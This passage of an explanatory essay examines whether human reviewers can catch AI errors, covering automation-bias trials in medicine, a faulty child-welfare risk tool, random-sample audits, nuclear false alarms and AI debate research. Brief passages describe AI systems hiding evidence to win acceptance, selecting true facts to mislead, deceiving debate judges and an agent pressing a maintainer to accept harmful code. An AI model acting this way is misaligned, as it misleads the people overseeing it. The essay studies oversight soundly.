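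The time an officer spends on each file limits what he can review. Nobody can read a set of intercepted messages in 20 seconds. A short final approval could still be adequate if other analysts had already spent hours on the same target, as the Israeli army's rules reportedly require. An officer could also spend an hour on a file and learn only what the software had selected for him.

It therefore matters whether anyone checked intelligence that didn't depend on the data the software used. If the software has marked a man because of a phone that used to belong to a militant, tracking the phone again will only confirm the mistake. A drone operator who watches the man or an informant who knows him could expose it. Computer records could show whether anyone opened the raw intelligence before each strike, how long they had it open, and whether they asked for another source. In Lavender's case,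 such records would help settle whether the unnamed officers or the army described the reviews correctly.

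## Doctors and child-welfare staff with access to the raw data

A log can show that an officer opened the raw intelligence, but opening it helps only if he can tell from it that the software is wrong. Two studies looked at people who could see the underlying evidence when a machine gave them wrong advice. Doctors in a German trial did worse with the failing machine than alone, while staff at an American child-welfare hotline often resisted their software's mistakes.

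### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The group included 18 final-year medical students and 11 experienced doctors. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and also saw the verdict of an AI system that they were told was 96% accurate. The researchers had in fact edited the verdicts so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

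The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than doctors working without its advice, whose accuracy did not fall significantly. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

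Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, much as British MPs and peers hope that a reviewer with her own view will resist a system's output. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording. The doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time and agreed with the AI's wrong verdict the other 48%, while those who saw the verdict first were right 65% of the time.

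Other research favours having clinicians judge the case first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. The heart-sound trial's result might differ partly because its AI gave only a one-word verdict.

The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording's sound waves. They meant the mismatch as an extra warning, but it may also have confused people. The doctors had no patient to examine and no medical history. A real system would also probably not fail so quickly or completely.

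Still, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a similar pattern. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, although they could all see the images.

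### Why the doctors gave way

Following the AI may have been reasonable, given what the doctors had read about it. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds on her own and believes that the AI is right about 96%, with unrelated errors. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 0.86

so she should change her answer. If she knew that the AI was right only half the time, the same calculation would give 0.2, and she should keep it. Like the judge who was wrong about the prosecutor's signal, she can reason correctly and still do worse than she would have done alone.

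She could have noticed a problem from how often she disagreed with the AI. With her own accuracy still at 80%, she would disagree with it about 26% of the time in the first block and 80% of the time in the last. But a disagreement does not show who is wrong, and the trial's published procedure does not mention telling doctors whether an answer was correct. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves first. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's verdict, confidence in their initial answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not show a comparable drop until the fourth block.

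A doctor who knew that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite, so an accurate figure for the AI's reliability would have been more useful to her than the recordings.

Whether the doctors' oversight worked depends on the comparison. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as working if the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the doctor alone. In the last three blocks, the doctors met the first standard but not the second, so switching the AI off would have been better.

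### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether the authorities would remove the child from home and whether someone would report the child again. If the score for removal reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

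*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied wrong scores caused by a fault in the tool. Some of the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of real information about a family, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made up to December 2017.

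Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They overrode the other 43% of wrong labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Some of the families investigated after a wrong label might have been investigated anyway because of what the caller had said.

Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good choices, because the county provided services to the family in more than half of the underrated cases that staff investigated, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for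 removal was more than 12 points too low.

They had made some use of the tool. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards.

Besides the tool's score, the staff had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and they could search the county's records on the family, including criminal history and earlier contact with child-welfare services. When the tool wrongly read part of this history as zero, the correct entry was still in the records. The staff had also learned to make these decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well.

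An employee who gives weight to the call and the records will depart from the score more often when it is wrong, even if she assumes the tool is working normally. This can protect individual families while the fault continues. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. But staff might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

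These results compare staff decisions with a corrected score, which is only a prediction. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so a case could get the mandatory label because its removal score was 18 instead of 17. Overriding such a label is much less impressive than recognising that an AI has misinterpreted heart sounds.

### Missed evidence and different readings

The two studies also differ in why the person and the machine might have disagreed. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, distinguish attention differences, in which the AI detects something the human missed, from comprehension differences, in which both have the same evidence but interpret it differently. For example, an AI might find a spot on an X-ray that a radiologist overlooked, or rate a spot they both found as more serious than she does.

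In the paper's model, a doctor and an AI system examine two places on a scan. Only an abnormality in one of them, the critical place, means that the patient is ill. Neither the doctor nor the AI knows for certain which place is critical. The doctor's attention skill is the probability that she notices an abnormality when there is one, and her comprehension skill is the probability that she correctly identifies the critical place. For simplicity, neither she nor the AI reports an abnormality that is not there.

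Suppose the doctor thinks the patient is healthy, but the AI reports illness and shows its reasons. If the AI finds an abnormality in the place she considers critical, she always changes her mind, because she can see what she missed. If it finds nothing there and relies on the other place, she changes her mind only if her comprehension skill is below a threshold, which is higher the better the AI is at identifying the critical place.

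If the AI gives only its verdict, she has to guess why it disagrees. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she missed something, in which case the patient is ill with probability 0.8, and a 40% chance that the AI merely interprets the scan differently, in which case the probability is 0.3. The overall probability of illness is then

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.6

and she follows the AI. If she had seen its reasons and found only a difference of interpretation, she would have put the probability at 0.3 and kept her own answer. An AI that hides its reasons can therefore be more persuasive, especially to people who know that they often miss things.

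According to Li and colleagues, hiding the AI's reasons generally makes decisions less accurate, although it can help when people reject good advice to look competent. The reasons can matter even when the doctor and the AI agree. If both conclude that the patient is healthy, the AI may have found an abnormality in the place the doctor considers critical and dismissed it. She would correct her mistake if she saw this, but she has no reason to look again when their conclusions match.

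The AI in the heart-sound trial gave no reasons. A murmur can be faint, so a doctor who read "abnormal" could easily think she had missed one. Replaying the recording and still hearing no murmur would not rule that out. Six of the AI's nine errors in the second and third blocks were false alarms.

At the hotline, staff often knew things the tool had missed. Li and colleagues also analyse this case, in which the human has found a problem and the AI reports none. The human then keeps her decision unless the AI disagrees about which evidence matters. This fits the staff's success at correcting scores that were too low. When a score was too high, employees could not easily rule out that the tool had found something in the hundreds of entries they had not read, and they showed little sign of correcting such errors except among the highest scores.

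This explanation is plausible, but neither study recorded why people disagreed with the machine. The explanation also assumes that an AI rarely reports things that are not there. If false alarms are common, an AI that points to an abnormality should be less persuasive, and Li and colleagues show that their main result can then reverse. The doctors could not have known how common false alarms had become.

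The type of task is another possible explanation. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found that people rely too much on machines in diagnosis, where there is an answer to discover, and distrust them too much in predicting what people will do. Heart sounds belong to the first type and child-welfare scores to the second. Expertise also matters because it can help someone both notice evidence and interpret it. In a 2026 test in the UK, an expert software maintainer rejected harmful code that an AI agent had pressed him to accept.

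### Advice that stops people looking

Access to raw data helps only people who use it, and good advice can make them stop. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decider who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather. They give an example in which a doctor has three types of patient:

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
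| Mildly ill | 30% | 1 |
| Would be harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 |
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 |

A doctor who knew each patient's type would treat the first and third groups and achieve an average value of 0.6 per patient. A doctor without AI does some tests and achieves 0.364. Her own net benefit is 0.120 after subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing.

Now suppose an AI system identifies every severely ill patient without error but cannot tell the other two types apart. The doctor treats the severely ill patients, which gives an average value of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients, so she treats none of them, and further tests are no longer worth the effort to her. The value to patients is 17.6% lower than without the AI, but her net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.3.

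The AI in this example makes no mistakes, and the doctor understands it perfectly. Patients are worse off because she stops doing the tests that would have found some of the mildly ill. Athey and colleagues also predicted that people would make less effort as AI improved, but here less effort makes the final decisions worse on average. Chen and colleagues show that, in such cases, decisions can get worse before they get better as the advice becomes more informative.

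They also prove that this kind of loss is impossible when there are only two possible states and the decider knows how reliable the advice is. A heart sound in the trial was either normal or abnormal, so the doctors' poor results need another explanation, such as their false belief that the AI was 96% accurate. Asylum claims and welfare cases can differ in many more ways, so advice could discourage useful checks even if officials knew exactly how reliable it was.

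Chen and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether people still order tests, read files and verify answers after receiving AI advice. The design of the advice could also help. Li and colleagues find that hiding an AI's reasons can sometimes lead people to gather more evidence, because they cannot settle a disagreement just by inspecting what it cites. But they also lose the information those reasons would have given them.

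### Choosing which facts to show

An AI system could instead point a busy decision-maker to the most useful parts of the original file. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that shows a few facts about each case and makes no recommendation. The algorithm can only select existing facts, so it cannot invent one, whereas a language model writing a summary might.

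A test of the idea used survey data about 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated buyer estimated each home's value and other characteristics from the facts the algorithm showed. The estimates did not account for why the algorithm had chosen those facts. An error score of 1 means the buyer did no better than with no facts, and 0 means the estimates were perfect.

| Facts shown | Error with the same facts for every home | Error with facts chosen for each home |
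|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Choosing different facts for each home more than halved the error when the buyer saw ten of them. Ten well-chosen facts also worked better than all 43. But the algorithm knew each home's value when it chose the facts, so it could select those that moved the buyer's estimate towards that value. A real adviser would usually not know the right answer, so this result is weak evidence that people are better off without the full file.

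An algorithm that can select true facts to bring a buyer closer to the right price could also select true facts to move her towards a wrong one. Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm's designer and the person deciding want the same thing, but note that a designer with different aims could deceive that person by leaving out what matters most.

A decider who knows how the algorithm selects facts can learn more from the same display. Suppose the algorithm can show only one of two yes-or-no answers, and shows the first when they match and the second when they differ. A decider who knows this rule can work out both answers from the one shown, but anyone else learns only that one. Guo and Spiess find that a rule designed for people who know it can serve people who don't very badly. They recommend designing for people who take the facts at face value, which is safer when nobody can be sure that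 users understand the rule.

### Reading a random sample

A decider who cannot read everything can also let chance choose what she reads. Suppose an office uses AI summaries to decide 300 cases a day, 2% of the summaries contain a serious error, and an official has time to read 24 files in full. There are six wrong summaries a day, and a random sample will include an average of 6 × 24/300 = 0.48 of them. The probability that it includes none is

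(276 × 275 × 274 × 273 × 272 × 271) / (300 × 299 × 298 × 297 × 296 × 295) = 0.604

because all six must be among the 276 files she does not read. She therefore finds at least one error on about 40% of days. The probability of finding none in ten days is 0.604^10, or about 0.6%, so over that period she is almost certain to find one.

During those ten days, the office receives 60 wrong summaries, and she reads the files for only about five of them. She has little control over most cases, but she can learn enough to change how the office uses the system or to stop using it. Access to raw data can therefore give people control over a system's general use without giving them control over each case.

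Her estimate of the error rate would be rough. If she found five errors in 240 files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.8%. A serious failure would be much easier to detect. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, her sample would average 2.4 errors a day and include at least one on 93% of days. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had to notice a failure while making their own diagnoses, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures because they can monitor many cases at once.

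The official must also be able to recognise an error when she reads the file. If she recognises only 60% of the errors in her sample, she still has about a 95% chance of finding at least one within ten days, but she will underestimate how common errors are.

The AI system must not choose the sample. Suppose it selects the 24 cases in which it is least confident, and these include three of the six wrong summaries. The official finds far more errors than she would in a random sample, so this is a good way to correct individual cases. But if the AI is confident about all its mistakes, she finds none and may conclude that it is working perfectly. The Allegheny tool, for instance, treated missing history as a true zero, so it had no basis for flagging the cases it was getting wrong.

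She could divide her time between 12 cases the AI selects and 12 drawn at random from all 300. The random cases would have about a 92% chance of including at least one error within ten days, whatever the AI flagged. When she finds an error, she can also look for others like it. For example, if a summary left out an arrest the claimant mentioned late in a long interview, the office can search other long transcripts for the same omission and reopen those cases, including ones nobody had read in full.

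## Nuclear early warning and the rule of two independent sensors

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so armed forces that watch for nuclear attack try to confirm a warning with a second source before anyone does something irreversible. Several Cold War false alarms tested this practice.

### Five missiles on a satellite screen

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko ("Eye") indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Chatham House places Oko's control centre at Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow, and describes relations between the two countries as extremely tense. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false.

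Petrov had no authority to launch anything. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above him, and only the top level could order a response. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before retaliating, so the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war probably goes too far. He was one of his superiors' advisers, and without his call they would have had only the computer's report.

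His reasons come from his own later accounts. *Nuclear Near Miss* in Johnson's Russia List reports that the incident stayed secret until the early 1990s. According to *Nuclear false alarm* in Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have begun a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

The radar could not immediately show whether the alarm was real, because it could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, which would have taken some minutes. Until then, the radar screen would have been clear even in a real attack. Petrov's best early evidence was therefore his knowledge of what an attack would probably look like, which made the alarm less plausible but could not rule it out. Investigators later traced the fault to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected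 off cloud tops as missile launches.

### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

The American alarms are better documented, because officials wrote about them within days or months. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that analyses warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

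NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, also received data straight from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officials there noticed that the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no missiles, although both systems were working normally. In less than six minutes, officers concluded that the warning was false.

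Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) says bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote much sooner after the event, but he had reason to reassure the president. The cause is also uncertain. Newspapers blamed an exercise tape that someone had loaded by mistake, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

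The next alarms came from a chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, to check that the lines worked. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. It showed 200 of them 18 seconds later, and 2,020 land-based missiles minutes after that. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and then 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly hit their targets already. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data arrived by another route.

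Senators Hart and Goldwater reported on their investigation in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Air Force staff told them that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

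Even so, the alarm lasted more than half an hour. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and SAC's crews started their engines again. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, finds it significant that operators gave the faulty display so much weight when they also had direct data showing no attack.

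Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's response prudent, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape and the crews could simply switch off their engines. They concluded that people had corrected the machine's error and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. But GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

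The best-known story from these alarms rests on memory. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates retold the account of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was informed by phone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, he learned in another call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit June better, but Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit November. He or Brzezinski may have combined the two incidents.

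### Why the second sensor should use different physics

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two sensors that work on different physical principles. In the American system, satellites first detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then bounce radio waves off the missile. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes the rule as requiring two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike.

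A second copy of the same sensor would protect against a broken part, but not against something that triggers a false alarm in both. An identical satellite with the same view as Cosmos 1382 would probably have raised the same false alarm over sunlit clouds. Radar would not have, because it does not detect sunlight. Radar can raise other false alarms, as in 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. But the moon does not look like a rocket launch to an infrared satellite.

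A second satellite is more useful if it looks from a different angle, since a reflection that is bright from one direction may be invisible from another. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines American warning procedures from 2011, which may have changed since. Under those procedures, satellite coverage of an area for regional warning counted as fully adequate only if two satellites could see all of it.

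The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose that each one falsely reports an attack ten times a year, and that each false alarm fills one ten-minute period. There are 52,560 such periods in a year. If the sensors' faults are unrelated, the expected number of periods a year in which both are wrong is

52,560 × (10/52,560)² = 0.0019

or one about every 526 years. Now suppose that one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that affects both sensors at once. They will then falsely confirm each other about once a year. Even if only one false alarm in a thousand has a shared cause, it will happen about once every 84 years, or six times as often as with unrelated faults. Removing shared causes can therefore matter much more than improving either sensor.

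Waiting for both sensors means missing more attacks and responding later. If each sensor detects 99% of real attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 98% of attacks will trigger both. Radar confirmation also comes minutes later. Armed forces therefore require less evidence for steps they can reverse. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack from even one source. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. Hayes reports that in regional wars, where missiles arrive sooner, American commanders accept more false warnings in exchange for speed.

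### What made the comparison possible

In the courtroom model, an independent test guaranteed the judge a minimum accuracy whatever the prosecutor did. The direct feeds gave the command posts similar protection against NORAD's faulty messages, but under unusually favourable conditions.

The question was only whether missiles were flying towards North America, and real missiles would have given off heat and reflected radio waves. By contrast, no instrument can measure whether an asylum seeker will face persecution if she returns home.

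The other command posts also received some data that NORAD did not filter. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. But data from the remaining radars, including those that tracked land-based missiles, reached the other three posts only through NORAD.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which gave officers a few minutes to compare the sources. A submarine-launched missile can arrive much sooner. An Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would not have had time to check a second source, even if he had one.

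The staff also knew how to read both displays, and constant practice with harmless signals gave them good reason to doubt a strange one. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between the command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, called because a sensor had picked up something harmless or someone had changed its settings. They counted only 147 conferences in the same period to evaluate possible threats to North America.

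Organisational separation helped protect this judgment. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who determine whether the country is under attack remain separate from those who respond. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, but nobody they interviewed disagreed.

### When both feeds pass through the same software

Two sensors that use different physics can still share a point of failure later in the warning system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that one part of NORAD's computer system handled all its communications, which made it the "single most critical element". In the 2011 procedures that Hayes describes, a ground station combines satellite data into reports for both regional and strategic warning, so a fault there could affect both.

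A second message can also be mistaken for confirmation. Under the same procedures, each sensor's report travels over a fast route and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the receiving computer deletes the duplicate. The duplicate protects against a broken line but provides no new evidence about the missile.

Suppose an AI system combined the satellite and radar data and showed officers only its conclusion, such as a 97% probability of attack. The sensors would still be independent, but the officers would have only one source. An error in the software could make both sensors appear to agree. To keep the protection of two independent sensors, officers would need to receive each sensor's data by a route that bypassed the AI.

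An AI system could also remove clues that helped in June 1980. The faulty chip produced implausible numbers that differed from one command post to the next. Software that sent the same convincing assessment to every post would eliminate two of the three reasons for doubt that staff gave Hart and Goldwater, leaving only the fact that the sensors showed no attack. The November 1979 alarm was closer to this case, because the simulated attack was convincing at first and the direct sensor data exposed it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* warns that calling NORAD might not help if its staff did not know how the AI had produced its assessment.

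Separate routes do not help if everyone interprets the data with the same mistaken expectation. According to the reconstruction, American procedures assumed the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and this assumption influenced the officers' judgment as well as their checklists. The checklists had no option for an officer who simply distrusted the display.

### Promises about the launch decision

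Governments' promises have mostly been about the final decision. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the annual US defence act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

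Neither promise sets rules for how AI may shape the warning or the options a leader receives. An earlier statement of US nuclear policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, made a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. This covers warning, but an officer might still satisfy it by passing on an AI system's assessment without any other source.

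*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* criticizes promises that focus on the launch decision. People already make nuclear decisions using information that computers have processed, so keeping a human in the loop guarantees little if that person relies on what the computer displays. The paper still treats human involvement as vital, but argues that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than whether the technology is AI.

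The options given to a president also matter. Under a launch-on-warning strategy, a country fires its own weapons before the incoming ones arrive, as bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* explains. In 1979 William Odom, the White House official who had forwarded Brown's memo, objected to a similar option in the American war plan. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the warning systems were not good enough to justify it and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. A president who is shown this option alongside an alarming assessment, and has only minutes to choose, makes the final decision but has little chance to question the assessment or the option.

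China may soon face the same problem. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China is developing the ability to strike back before an enemy's first nuclear weapons explode, which makes false signals and misread data more dangerous. Promising to keep humans in control would not by itself give Chinese leaders a second source of warning or more time to decide.

There is also a good case for using AI in warning. Hayes notes that recent wars have involved hundreds of missiles in a day, while the main American ground station handles six to 20 on a quiet shift. He thinks some staff probably walk between consoles looking for discrepancies that others have missed. Software could do this continuously. In June 1980 it could have flagged within seconds that the command posts' displays showed different numbers, and that no explosions had been reported even though 220 missiles had supposedly landed. Better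 software might also distinguish sunlit clouds from rockets more reliably, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to think.

Developers could measure how often such a system raised false alarms by running it on years of ordinary sensor data. Their tests of how reliably it detected a large nuclear attack would be weaker, because they would have only simulations. Using AI to look for discrepancies between the satellite and radar displays would therefore be safer than replacing those displays with its conclusions, because officers would still have both sources if the AI failed. They would also need regular practice in judging alarms without it. In the heart-sound trial, doctors could replay every recording and still followed a failing AI.

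## Two AI advisers arguing before a less expert judge

Officers could check a missile warning against radar because a real attack leaves physical traces that a second instrument can measure. A judge or caseworker rarely has such a measurement, but she can ask for a second adviser. A long-standing proposal is to choose one who wants the opposite outcome from the first. The second adviser then has a reason to look for whatever the first left out, and she doesn't have to know in advance what that might be.

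### When opposed advisers reveal more

Milgrom and Roberts examined this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), for advisers who can prove what they say. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decider may not need competing advisers, because she can assume that anything an adviser withholds would hurt his case. If she is neither sophisticated nor well informed, adding a second adviser is not generally enough to make up for it. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove her need for background knowledge and suspicion.

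If a defence lawyer had the same file as the prosecutor who withheld 150 proofs of innocence, the lawyer would present those proofs and raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 85%, even if the judge had never suspected the prosecutor. A second prosecutor would also withhold the proofs, and a defence lawyer who had seen only the first prosecutor's summary could not produce them.

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives another reason to use two advisers, that they are easier to motivate than one. Suppose a search for evidence on either side of a question succeeds 40% of the time, and finding evidence on both sides leaves things as they are. The decider cannot see how hard anyone has searched, so she can base rewards only on her decision. A single investigator who is paid whenever she decides to change something has a 40% chance of payment if he searches on one side. Searching on both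 raises it only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because the second search often cancels the first. An advocate who is paid only when his own side wins raises his chance from zero to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% by searching, even if his opponent searches too. The second search adds 8 percentage points to the single investigator's chance of payment, while each advocate's search adds 24 points to his own, so a reward one-third as large is enough to motivate an advocate.

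AI systems don't need wages, but the single investigator also has a reason to hide the evidence for one side when he finds evidence for both. An AI system trained to get its recommendations accepted could learn to do the same.

### The judge hears from a defence lawyer

In the original courtroom example, 30% of defendants were guilty, but the prosecutor's investigation led the judge to convict 60%. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can run any further test. On his own, he would gather no evidence, because the judge acquits everyone without evidence. When the two lawyers compete, the judge learns all the facts. The conviction rate falls to 30%, and every verdict is correct.

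The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the 600 defendants at exactly even odds of guilt. If the defence lawyer proves one of them guilty, as the unexpected witness did, slightly fewer than half of the other 599 are guilty, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor can reply by proving one person innocent. That leaves 299 guilty and 299 innocent, and the judge convicts all 598. The defence lawyer then has a reason to prove another person guilty.

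The lawyers in the model choose their tests at the same time, so this exchange only illustrates why they cannot settle on tests that leave the judge uncertain. If her belief in guilt is above 0 but below 0.5, the prosecutor gains from a test that raises it to 0.5 in some cases and lowers it to 0 in the rest. If it is at least 0.5 but below 1, the defence lawyer gains from a test that lowers it to just under 0.5 in some cases and makes her certain of guilt in the rest. One of the lawyers therefore gains from another test unless the judge is already certain.

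Besides opposed interests, this result requires each lawyer to be able to run any test at no cost, including one aimed at the people his rival's test has flagged. The judge must also understand every test and process all the evidence without effort. In the model, a lawyer can therefore add to the other's information but can't obscure it with useless messages. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, which can make dozens of factual claims in a single conversation.

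Both advisers may also want to hide the same information. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a trial in which a terrorist has confessed and the judge should convict only if the CIA obtained the confession legally. Evidence about the CIA's methods would help terrorists prepare for interrogation, and both lawyers want to prevent that, to a degree measured by a number c. If c is below 4, the lawyers still reveal everything, and if it is above 25, they reveal nothing. For values in between, they can stop revealing evidence once the judge's belief that the confession was legal is at most 1/2 − 1/√c or at least 1/2 + 1/√c.

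If c is 16, these limits are 0.25 and 0.75. If her prior is 0.3, the lawyers could leave her belief at 0.25 in 90% of cases and at 0.75 in the other 10%. She would then be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she heard no evidence and 100% if they revealed everything.

A similar problem could arise with AI advisers from rival companies. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two firms advertise to a consumer, and either both products are good, both are bad, or only the second firm's is good. Competition between the firms reveals whether only the second product is good. When the products are alike, the consumer may never learn whether both are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good. Rival AI companies might likewise expose faults in each other's systems but not mention weaknesses that all their systems share.

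Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared one adviser with two competing advisers who revealed information in turn and found that the two revealed more in total. The theory is less settled. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that advisers with directly opposed interests typically reveal everything, but cites other settings in which competition reduces disclosure.

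### AI systems in debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. Developers can train the systems by rewarding the one that persuades the judge. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

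A debate could save the judge a lot of reading. If one AI system says that an asylum seeker never mentioned an arrest, and the other quotes her description of it from page 38 of a 50-page interview transcript, the official judging the debate can settle the matter by reading that one page. The official still has to open the transcript, because the second system could have invented the quotation.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) assigns this adviser the correct answer half the time. This setup represents a supervisor judging an AI system without hearing any criticism of it.

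*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an early experiment in which human judges answered questions about a text that only the advisers could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing one person. With AI advisers, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a single adviser, so debate did not help.

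The AI systems of the time were bad at deceiving judges, which may explain part of this result. Judges were right 87% of the time when the single AI adviser argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Even when judges of the human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

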